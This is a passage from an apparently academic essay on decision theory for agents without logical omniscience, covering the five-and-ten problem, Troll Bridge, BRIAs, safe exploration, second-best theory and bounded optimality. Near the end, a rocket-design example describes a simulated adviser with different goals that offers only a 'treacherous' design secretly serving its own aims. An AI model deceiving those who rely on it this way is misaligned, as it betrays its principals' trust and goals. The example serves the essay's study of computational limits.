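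These approximations show that exact mutual prediction requires much less than full logical omniscience, but they do not yet apply to a bounded agent. A player that has to move today would be relying on an estimate with an unknown error, as it would with credences that are coherent only in the limit. FairBotₖ has an unknown threshold, but it always halts, and above the threshold it is certain to cooperate.

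The players must also share one oracle, which is partly why they reach equilibrium. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are equally consistent, and different reflective oracles can give different answers. The drivers will agree if they consult the same oracle, but may crash if they don't. Two AI systems from different developers would have no obvious reason to use the same oracle.

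## Making decisions without logical omniscience

An agent with sensible credences still needs a way to choose between actions. To maximize expected utility, it has to know how good each available action would be, including those it will not take. The usual method is to condition on taking the action, which involves dividing by the agent's credence that it will take that action.

Suppose the agent is a deterministic program that knows its own code. If it is logically omniscient, it has credence 1 in the action it will take and credence 0 in every other action. Conditioning on any of those other actions means dividing 0 by 0, so the agent cannot compare its choice with the alternatives.

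Giving up logical omniscience can remove the division by zero, but the agent may still misjudge its actions. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an agent that will almost certainly take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the better action, the agent expects to be damaged and to pay a large sum for a reset. The better action therefore looks bad to the agent, which keeps avoiding it.

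Recent work on agents that predict their own actions faces the same difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent's model to give every possible history a positive probability, a condition called a "grain of uncertainty". Including a single hypothesis on which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition, which makes the value of every action well defined. But the paper's convergence theorem covers only predictions along the history the agent actually experiences, so it does not guarantee accurate values for actions the agent never takes. The most general agents in the theory also rely on reflective oracles, so they are not bounded.

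### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. The agent knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of this form:

If I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars.

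If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, contrary to what one would expect.

Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
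3. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove S.
5. The agent finds the proof of S and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and S is true. The mistake is in the agent's decision rule, which treats "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a prediction of what the agent would get by taking the $10. That sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. "If I take the $10, I get a million dollars" is true for the same reason. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof is already correct.

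Searching through short proofs first can help in easy cases. An agent that does this will take the $10 here, because the proof that taking the $10 pays $10 is very short. But that proof gets longer as the world becomes harder to predict, while the misleading proof barely grows.

Replacing proofs with credences does not remove the problem either. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff of each bill, conditional on taking it, and each day takes the bill with the higher estimate. One can construct an inductor in which a single trader starts with most of the money and bets that the $10 would pay nothing. These bets are cancelled whenever the agent takes the $5. The agent therefore takes the $5 every day, so the trader never loses money and can repeat the bets the next day. The inductor still satisfies the logical induction criterion, because no trader can profit by correcting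 the price of bets that are always cancelled.

### Logical counterfactuals

The agent needs to know what would happen if its program produced an output that, as a matter of mathematics, it does not produce. Researchers call this a logical counterfactual. Ordinary counterfactuals, such as "if I had dropped the glass, it would have broken", describe events that did not happen but were logically possible. Most theories of counterfactuals cover only these cases.

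The problem is worse when other parts of the world depend on the same program. Suppose two identical programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, treats the other player's choice as fixed. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so causal decision theory recommends defecting. This calculation includes cases in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, which cannot happen. Soares and Fallenstein would instead suppose that the shared program gives a different output, which changes both players' choices together. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

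It is much less clear what else should change. If the opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the opponent's choice should presumably shift too. But the world may also contain programs that predict the agent roughly, or that resemble it without referring to it. Soares and Fallenstein had no general rule for such cases and were not sure that a satisfactory one exists, though they thought a theory of logical uncertainty might help. Logical induction appeared soon afterwards but did not supply the rule, as the agent that keeps taking the $5 shows. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that they have no satisfying account of how to do this reasoning in practice. They point to the human brain as evidence that reasonable heuristics exist. That is encouraging for engineers, but it does not show how far to trust a particular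 heuristic.

### Forced exploration

One remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with at least some small probability ε, whatever it expects the result to be. If the agent in the five-and-ten problem takes the $10 on 1% of days, the trader who bet that it would pay nothing loses money on those days, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly all the time. The agent must be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration days as a special case and learn nothing from them about other days.

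An obvious problem with forcing an agent to explore is that some actions are too dangerous to try. Demski's example in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* is a button that destroys the world, which the agent would eventually press.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration, because an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a candidate for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the candidate's source code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft but would never hire someone who steals routinely. A candidate who learned from the random thefts would wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing is worthwhile.

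A variant of the five-and-ten problem gives a numerical example. Suppose the agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 multiplied by the probability that a predictor gave to its taking the $5. The predictor cannot foresee when the agent will explore. If the agent takes the $5 on 99% of days, it earns 5 + 99 = $104 on those days and 10 + 99 = $109 on the others. So it learns that taking the $10 is worth $5 more, and switches. Once it takes the $10 on 99% of days, it earns only 10 + 1 = $11 on those days. An agent that kept taking the $5 would be far richer, but causal decision theorists would still defend the switch because the bonus is already settled when the agent chooses.

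Without using randomness, an agent can follow a "chicken rule": if it becomes certain that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action. This blocks the misleading proof in the five-and-ten problem, because the agent can never be sure of its own choice. Sam Eisenstat found a case where the rule causes trouble, which Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10. Crossing would then look worse than staying, so the agent would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore make that statement true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. The agent never crosses, even if the payoff from the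 explosion is −0.000001 instead of −10.

Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on logical induction would fail in a similar way if the troll also punishes exploration. It might cross safely for a long time, then discover the argument and stop. In the later essay, Demski proposes keeping the agent's counterfactual expectations separate from its conditional ones. The two would agree in real situations, because otherwise a bookmaker could exploit the agent, but they could differ inside a hypothetical argument like this one. Demski had not yet constructed such a theory.

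### Promises and tests

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer avoid counterfactuals by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives over an infinite sequence of decisions.

In each round, the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It chooses an option, announces an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent did not choose. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. The theory considers every hypothesis that a computer can calculate within some time limit.

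An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two requirements.

- It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards may be positive for a while, but in the long run it must not stay above any positive number.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it infinitely often by doing what it recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over these tests, of the reward minus the promise. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

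In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the $10 is worth 1 and the $5 is worth 0.5. An agent that always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5 does not overestimate. But one hypothesis recommends the $10 and promises 1, which is more than the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent has to test it. Each test yields exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent has no grounds to reject it. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. To avoid overestimating, it must then get a reward of 1 on average, which it can do only by taking the $10 almost always. The argument doesn't require the agent to work out what would happen if it did something else.

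The promises matter because a simpler rule, "repeat whatever has earned high rewards", can undervalue good hypotheses. Suppose the options are always numbers, and the agent's reward is the number it picks. If the agent tests "pick the largest" mainly when every number is below 0.5, and tests a worse rule when larger numbers are available, the worse rule will earn higher rewards. Comparing each reward with a promise made for that decision corrects for this.

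### Betting on binary digits of π

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each round. In round t, the first option pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π, and the second pays a known amount that alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, it should choose the first option when the known payment is 0.4 and the second when it is 0.6.

One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record is always 0, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.4 and 0.6 in alternate rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet on π and promises 0.49. Its tests pay 0.5 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49 in every round. The same argument works for 0.499 and so on, for any promise below 0.5. In the limit, the agent's estimates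 must therefore be at least 0.5 in rounds where the sure payment is 0.4 and at least 0.6 in the others, which average to at least 0.55. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least 0.55 on average, and only the sensible policy achieves that.

A hypothesis that recommends π and predicts 0.9 does not change this. Its record falls by about 0.4 per test, reaching about −400 after 1,000 tests. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis as long as it never stops testing it occasionally.

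Two theorems generalize the example. If some option is guaranteed to yield at least a certain reward, and a fast program can identify the option and the reward, a BRIA will average at least that reward in the long run. If an option's rewards look random, a BRIA will average at least their mean. "Random" means much the same here as in the generalized Benford test, except that the rewards must look random to anyone with the agent's computing power, not just to the hypotheses, because the agent decides when to test the hypotheses.

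### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a BRIA can exist by constructing one in which hypotheses bid for control. Each hypothesis has some money. In every round, it bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. The winning bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and with it the power to outbid others.

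Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even a bankrupt one eventually gets another test. In one suitable scheme, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Over a million rounds, the allowances total less than 24. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed this sum, so it averages at most 0.000024 per round over that period.

Learning which option to choose can take far longer. Suppose a hypothesis that recommends the $5 keeps winning with honest bids of 0.5. The first hypothesis on the list to recommend the $10 can save enough to outbid it after about 50 rounds if it is third on the list, but needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds if it is tenth.

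Except in trivial cases, the agent has to do more computation than the hypotheses it covers, just as a logical inductor has to do more than its traders. Otherwise a hypothesis could always recommend an option that the agent was about to reject, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

### When the world contains the agent

Suppose option A gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent that maximizes reward cannot make this choice without contradiction. If it knows that it will choose A, then B is worth 1, so it should choose B. If it knows that it will choose B, then B is worth 0, so it should choose A.

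A BRIA avoids this problem because it never evaluates the option it rejects. Whenever it chooses B, it receives 0. A hypothesis that recommends A with a promised reward of 0.5 is always accurate, so the agent must come to receive 0.5 on average and choose A almost always. The requirements on a BRIA do not depend on the reward of 1 that B "would have" yielded each time the agent chose A.

Many theories of learning instead require low regret, the gap between the reward the agent received and what the best alternative would have given. No deterministic agent can have low regret here. An agent with a private source of randomness can, but Oesterheld and colleagues think a theory of rationality should not depend on having one. They also show that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses A, and suppose A gives a reward of 1/4 + p/2 and B gives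 p/4 more. An agent that always chooses A receives 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, because B would have given 1. If it always chose B, it would have no regret but receive only 1/4.

In problems where others predict the agent, BRIAs therefore tend to choose the action recommended by evidential decision theory, which favours the action that would be the best news. In the variant with a $100 bonus, suppose the predictor can calculate the agent's choice exactly. The agent then earns $105 whenever it takes the $5, even as a test, and $10 whenever it takes the $10, so a BRIA will learn to take the $5. A BRIA's tests need not be random, so a strong enough predictor can foresee them too. If the predictor is too weak to do so, taking the $5 loses its advantage.

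### Games between bounded agents

The folk theorem describes the possible long-run outcomes when two BRIAs play the same game against each other in every round. Each player has a security level, the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed action whatever the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a player who defects gets at least 1. (Dividing the payoffs by 3 would put them between 0 and 1, as the theory requires.) For any pattern of play that gives both players more than their security levels on average, there are two BRIAs whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, no BRIA earns less than its security level in the long run.

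Two BRIAs can therefore learn to cooperate almost all the time and earn an average reward of nearly 2 each. Each agent cares only about its reward in the current round, so this result differs from the folk theorems in economics, in which players cooperate for fear of losing future rewards. Agents that minimize regret end up defecting.

The proof shows how cooperation survives. Suppose both agents cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate a reward of 1.5. They use the other rounds to test hypotheses, and whenever one agent is testing, the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 2.5 then earns 1 in each test and loses credibility, although defecting in an ordinary round would have earned 3. This meets the requirements because there must be infinitely many tests, but they need not be representative.

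The agents in the proof coordinate their tests, but the theorem does not show that two separately designed BRIAs would do the same. It also allows much worse results. For example, two BRIAs could defect together in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, for an average payoff of 1.01. The theorem shows that cooperation is compatible with this kind of rationality, whereas the theorem about FairBots predicts that particular programs will cooperate.

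### Choices that happen only once

Like the logical induction criterion, the theory places no condition on any single round. Oesterheld and colleagues state that a BRIA must eventually learn to treat distant binary digits of π as even bets, but need not do so at the start. If it faces only one choice, between a certain 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π, the theory permits either option.

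Irreversible choices are even harder to handle, because the theory ignores how a choice affects later rounds. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 0.9 today but reduces every later reward to 0, while leaving it alone gives 0.5 every day. A BRIA may press it. From then on, the agent can estimate 0, receive 0 and still satisfy both requirements. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike noticed the same problem with a common standard for learning agents. Once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad, so they all count as optimal.

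An agent that never stops testing is likely to fall into such a trap. If each test of some kind has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tests and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general result of this kind for agents that, in any computable environment, eventually do as well as possible from whatever situation they are in. Unless the true environment offers nearly maximal rewards forever, such an agent will with probability 1 either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction, which the paper counts as incapacitation. The theorem does not apply directly to a BRIA, which does not have to meet this standard of optimality. But a BRIA must also keep testing hypotheses that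 promise more than it expects, and it can safely stop only if its estimate is already at the maximum.

No other learning rule can solve the problem without further assumptions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, one leading to permanently high rewards and the other to permanently low rewards. The agent cannot tell which is which before choosing and cannot correct a mistake, so it needs information from somewhere other than its own trials.

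Demski would let the agent explore only when it believes an experiment is safe and worthwhile, so the agent's safety depends on its initial beliefs about traps. Another approach is to let the agent ask a mentor for help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, an agent that doesn't ask constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its performance approaches the mentor's.

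The 2025 paper extends this to agents that also pursue rewards, assuming that what an agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones. The agent asks its mentor for help when a situation is unlike anything it has seen. The guarantee is weak when situations differ in many ways. If they vary along n dimensions, the bound on the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. For ten dimensions and a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 530,000, or more than half a point per step when rewards lie between 0 and 1. When a choice is both unfamiliar and irreversible, the agent asks the mentor, so the outcome depends on whether the mentor knows the answer.

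## Approximating an ideal, or doing the best a machine can

Many people who accept that no machine can be logically omniscient still use the ideal agent as a guide. They reason that if a perfect agent would do X, a bounded agent should come as close to X as it can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a bridge principle, because it connects a standard for ideal agents to the conduct of real ones. Its example is consistency. Nobody can check all their beliefs for contradictions, but a reflective adult checks more of them than a young child does, and seems more rational for doing so.

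The principle is false in general, because coming closer to an ideal in one respect can leave an agent worse off overall. Some theorists therefore set the ideal agent aside and look for the best program that a given machine can run.

### The theory of the second best

The best-known argument against the bridge principle comes from economics. In the standard model, an economy allocates resources perfectly only if it meets a long list of conditions, such as the price of each good equaling the cost of producing one more unit. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if a government cannot meet one of these conditions, meeting the others may make people worse off.

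For example, a city may be unable to charge drivers for the congestion they cause. If it sells train tickets below cost, raising fares to cost would satisfy the condition for trains but push passengers onto crowded roads. As long as the roads are free, the best fare may be below cost.

In *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017), Lipsey describes the result as purely negative. Governments should not apply the rules for a perfect economy one at a time, but they also need not wait until they have calculated the best policy for the whole economy.

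Wiens (2019) extends the theorem beyond economics. Schwarz explains in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* why the theorem does not rule out every kind of approximation. The proof assumes that the value of one feature depends on the others. If a situation's value is the sum of separate goods, and more of each is always better, it still makes sense to get as much of them as possible. Even then, the underlying quantities need not be near their ideal levels. If the ideal level of something is 7 and only levels below 6 are possible, the best of those might be 2.

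### Two equivalent sentences

The same problem arises for credences. Suppose an agent knows that sentences A and B are equivalent, but not that both are false, and has a credence of 0.5 in each. A logically omniscient agent would have a credence of 0 in both. If the agent lowers its credence in B to 0 and leaves A alone, one of its credences becomes exactly right and the other is no worse.

But a bookmaker who knows only that A and B are equivalent can now make a sure profit, which this bookmaker could not do at the original prices. The bookmaker gets a $1 ticket on B from the agent for nothing and sells the agent a $1 ticket on A for 50 cents. Because A and B are equivalent, the two tickets pay the same amount, so the bookmaker is certain to gain 50 cents.

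By other measures, the change is an improvement. The sum of the squared errors falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A bookmaker who knows that both sentences are false could gain $1 by selling both tickets at the old prices, but only 50 cents at the new ones. Schwarz's condition explains the difference. Squared errors add up sentence by sentence, so correcting one credence always lowers their sum, whereas safety from the less informed bookmaker depends on the two prices in combination. Whether the change is good for the agent depends on what it uses its credences for.

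Daoust's *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* gives an example in which coherence reduces accuracy. An agent's evidence supports a credence of 0.5 in P, but a flaw in its reasoning leaves it stuck at 0.6. It can still choose its credence in not-P. Coherence requires 0.4, but the evidence supports 0.5. The expected squared error in the credence in not-P is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.26 at 0.4, so satisfying one more requirement of rationality makes the agent less accurate in expectation. If it chooses 0.5 instead, its credences add up to 1.1, and a bookmaker can make a sure profit of 10 cents by selling it a ticket that pays $1 if P is true for 60 cents and one that pays $1 if P is false for 50 cents.

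Daoust (2024) argues in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* that Lipsey and Lancaster's mathematical model itself applies to some Bayesian problems and to some questions about how researchers should divide their work.

### When approximate coherence pays

Staffel (2015) points out in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* that the usual theory classifies credences only as coherent or incoherent. Someone whose credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1.01 is classified as incoherent, and so is someone whose credences add up to 1.9. To say that the first person is doing better, one needs a measure of incoherence and a reason to care about it.

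Julia Staffel and Glauber De Bona gave a reason to approximate coherence. Konek writes in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* that Staffel shows that for any incoherent credences, some way of moving them towards coherence is guaranteed both to make them more accurate and to reduce how much a bookmaker can extract from them. Konek thinks the argument needs a small change.

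If an agent has credence 0.6 in both φ and not-φ, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each for a total of $1.20. Each ticket pays $1 if its proposition is true, so the agent is certain to lose 20 cents. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. If the agent moves halfway there, to 0.55 and 0.55, its sure loss falls to 10 cents, and the sum of its squared errors falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whether φ is true or false. Moving to other coherent credences can reduce accuracy. Credences of 0.9 in φ and 0.1 in not-φ, for example, are much less accurate than the original ones if φ is false.

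The agent with the two equivalent sentences can make a similar move. It can change the prices from 50 cents and 0 to 25 cents each, which removes the sure loss and reduces the total squared error whether both sentences are true or both are false. The agent should therefore adjust the prices together rather than one at a time.

This is a good defence of approximate coherence among sentences whose logical relations the agent already knows. It is much less useful for logical uncertainty. Suppose the agent has neither proved nor refuted a sentence T. The guaranteed improvement is to raise its credence in T if T is a theorem and to lower it if T is refutable, so the agent would have to settle the question to know which change to make. When there are many sentences, working out which way to adjust its credences can be very hard even if the agent knows all the relevant rules, because checking coherence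 is NP-complete.

### Agents with no ideal counterpart

Daoust raises a different objection to measuring distance from an ideal, which is that some agents have evidence no ideal agent could have. To judge an agent's credences fairly, we should compare them with those of an ideal agent that has the same evidence, just as it would be unfair to compare someone who hasn't seen a coin land with someone who has.

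In Daoust's example, a person taking a famous psychology test reads a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Like about 80% of the participants in the original study, the person says that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which breaks the laws of probability. The person then reads the study, recognises the mistake, and sensibly decides to rely more on other people for problems of this kind. An ideal agent never makes such a mistake, so it cannot know that it has made one. Therefore, no ideal agent's response could serve as the standard.

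One reply is to imagine an ideal adviser who knows about the person's limitations. Daoust thinks this works as a source of advice but does not support the Bayesian ideal, because the adviser would probably recommend quick rules of thumb. Another reply is to apply the comparison only to requirements like coherence, which do not depend on evidence, but that leaves most other Bayesian requirements undefended.

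Daoust does not conclude that approximation is useless, because in many cases agents do not know about their own failings. Under logical uncertainty, though, they normally do, and this is the difficult case. Anyone with a credence of 0.1 that a distant digit of π is 7 knows that they have not calculated it. A logically omniscient agent could not know this about itself, so it never has to decide how to act on an unfinished calculation.

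### Is Bayesian reasoning the active ingredient?

A defender of the ideal can say that it is valuable because it explains why ordinary reasoning works when it does. Perhaps ordinary reasoning works because it contains some Bayesian reasoning, just as willow bark relieves pain because it contains a substance like aspirin. Richard Ngo criticises this view in *Against strong bayesianism*.

Ngo compares the ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up the best response to every possible input in a gigantic table. Blockhead would behave perfectly without thinking, so studying it would teach us little about thinking. Ngo says that an ideal Bayesian isn't thinking either, since it simulates every possible universe and discards those that don't match its observations. Thinking and this procedure may give the same answers in the limit without having much else in common.

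Ngo also imagines someone trying to become more like an ideal Bayesian. Ideal Bayesians do not learn from old evidence, consider every hypothesis however far-fetched, have infinitely precise credences, and gain nothing from making predictions in advance. A person who copied any of these traits would reason worse. The useful advice that remains, such as starting from base rates and changing one's mind when the evidence changes, does not depend on a theory of ideal agents. Ngo suspects that similar arguments apply to logical inductors, though with less confidence.

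One commenter replied with an analogy to the Carnot engine, a theoretical engine of maximum efficiency. Its equations don't save fuel by themselves, but an engineer who understands them may notice where an engine wastes heat. Another commenter reported a similar case, in which a company's spelling checker contained a calculation that nobody there recognised as a form of Bayes's rule. The commenter noticed that it gave unequal weights to two quantities that should have been weighted equally. The cause was that the company had been testing the program partly on its training data, and fixing this improved the program.

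The spelling checker is a single anecdote, but it shows how an ideal can be useful. The commenter used Bayes's rule to find a fault, then judged the repair by how well the program performed rather than by how closely it matched an ideal Bayesian.

### Approximation can be as hard as the exact answer

No fast program can approximate the right Bayesian answer to every problem unless all the problems in NP have fast solutions. The three-colour problem shows why.

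Take a network of N points and give each one of three colours at random. Also toss a fair coin. An agent then learns that one of two things has happened:

- The coin landed heads, and no two linked points have the same colour.
- The coin landed tails, and the agent won a lottery with odds of 1 in 1,000 × 3^N.

If no colouring of the network avoids a match, the coin must have landed tails. If K colourings do, the credence in heads should be

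K / (K + 0.001)

which is above 0.999 even when K is 1. The right answer is therefore either 0 or almost 1, and an estimate that could be wrong by as much as 0.49 would still reveal whether a colouring exists. But deciding this is NP-complete. An agent that always answers 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, and no fast method can guarantee to do noticeably better on all such problems.

Random sampling does not help here. If a network of 100 points has only a few valid colourings, a program that tried colourings at random would need about 10^47 attempts to find one. A machine therefore cannot always approximate the ideal, but many practical problems are far easier, so this does not show that approximate Bayesian methods are useless.

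### When limits change the problem

A limit on computing power can also create problems that an ideal agent does not have. Keeping a key secret from eavesdroppers was one example. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes another, which uses a cryptographic hash function to scramble any string into one that looks random. Calculating the output is quick, but as far as anyone knows, the only way to find an input with a particular kind of output is to try inputs until one works.

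In the example, an agent wants a rocket design. A design works only if its hash starts with 100 zeros. The first digit of the design shows whether the rocket is treacherous, meaning it secretly serves someone else's goals. The agent would need about 10^30 attempts to find a working design, but can check any given design instantly. It simulates a second agent, which has different goals and happens to know two working designs, one honest and one treacherous. The second agent offers only the treacherous one. The first agent accepts it, because it prefers a treacherous rocket to one that doesn't work.

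An agent with unlimited computing power would find the honest design and ignore the offer, so it would never need a policy for dealing with better-informed advisers it cannot trust. A machine a million times faster than the original would be just as dependent on the offer, because it would still need 10^24 times as long as the original takes for one attempt. Logical inductors have a version of this problem, because a trader can discover a mathematical fact before the inductor does, and the inductor then learns about it only through the trader's bets.

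### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define good performance without using an ideal agent as the target. An agent has bounded optimality if it runs the best program available for its machine and environment:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), taken over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. **E** is a set of possible environments, each with a probability. V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l. The "argmax" is the program with the highest value.

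The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so slow thinking automatically lowers V. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose a perfect move, but it would lose on time. Under tournament rules, some program does best on a given computer, even if nobody knows which one. For a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, there are 2^(2^26) possible programs.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three decision procedures. A quick one takes 2 seconds and yields an expected reward of 0.2, a medium one takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and a slow one takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment between 0 and 10 seconds. The agent then acts on the best recommendation it has, and gets nothing if no procedure has finished. Running the slow procedure alone succeeds 30% of the time and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The values of the main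 options, on this machine and on one twice as fast, are:

| Program | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium only | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Slow only | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Quick, then medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.21 | 0.455 |

An agent that could think instantly would always use the slow procedure, because that procedure finds the best actions. A machine that imitates this agent does well if it is fast enough, but the original machine does better with the medium procedure.

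Limits on the agent can also change the solution to a game. If two players with unlimited computing power play the Prisoner's Dilemma for a fixed, known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman showing that players with limited memory can mostly cooperate in equilibrium. The theorem applies when each player is a simple machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

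Finding the exact best program is usually impractical, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has this property if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it would do at least as well on all sufficiently complex problems as any other program does on the original machine.

They show how to build such a program even when nobody knows the deadline. It runs procedures designed for deadlines of 1 second, 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on, in turn. Running the first four takes at most 15 seconds, or less than 4 seconds on a machine four times as fast. So if the deadline falls between 4 and 8 seconds, the faster machine already has an answer as good as the best the original machine could have produced in that time. A de-idealization should provide this kind of result, because it shows how much extra computing power makes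 up for not knowing the deadline.

### The value of a computation

An agent that can keep thinking also has to decide when to stop. The value of a computation is the expected utility of the action the agent will choose after it, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the expected utility lost to the delay.

In the earlier choice between a certain 0.6 and a payoff equal to a distant binary digit of π, an agent that hasn't calculated the digit should take the 0.6. If it calculates the digit first, it will get 1 half the time and take the 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. The calculation is therefore worth 0.2, minus the value of the time and computing resources it uses. If the certain payoff were 0.99, the calculation would be worth only 0.005 before that deduction. A logically omniscient agent gains nothing from any computation, because it already knows the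 result.

Evaluating one step at a time can mislead the agent. Suppose the uncertain payoff is 1 if two distant digits match and 0 if they differ. Calculating one digit leaves the credence in a match at 0.5, so that step looks worthless. Calculating both raises the expected payoff by 0.2, before subtracting anything for the computation used.

There is also a regress, because estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, and the agent could ask whether that is worth doing, and so on. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that agents should maximize expected utility, taking into account the time and other resources that deliberation uses. Russell and Subramanian object that choosing the best way to think about a decision is often harder than making the decision. For example, a chess program would have to work out which positions are worth examining, and this might take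 longer than examining them.

Bounded optimality ends the regress by evaluating whole programs. The best chess program might contain a crude rule, such as "spend three minutes on each move". It does not have to calculate during the game whether the rule is a good one. The rule is good enough if no other program the machine can run would do better on average. But somebody still has to find the program, and the formula does not include the work of finding it.

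### Rational use of a limited mind

Resource-rational analysis applies the same idea to people. Researchers specify a task, the mental operations a person could use, and the time and effort those operations take. They then work out the best way to use the operations and compare it with what people do. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths are two of its main proponents.

For example, suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which has a 70% chance of being right given their evidence. They cannot access this figure directly, but they can imagine outcomes, and 70% of the outcomes they imagine favour that option. Each choice takes 10 seconds to carry out, and imagining an outcome takes one second. If they imagine one outcome before each choice, they choose correctly 58% of the time, which is about 3.2 correct choices a minute. Taking a majority of three raises their accuracy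 to 61%, but the extra time reduces the rate to 2.8 a minute. Guessing without imagining any outcomes gives 3.0. The best policy is therefore to imagine a single outcome and act on it.

An observer who saw this person choose the worse option 30% of the time might call them irrational, since an ideal agent would always choose the better one. The analysis explains the behaviour as a good use of slow mental operations. But a researcher who can choose the task, the operations, and how much time or effort they take after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look rational. The explanation is convincing only if there is separate evidence for how much time or effort the operations take, or if it predicts something new.

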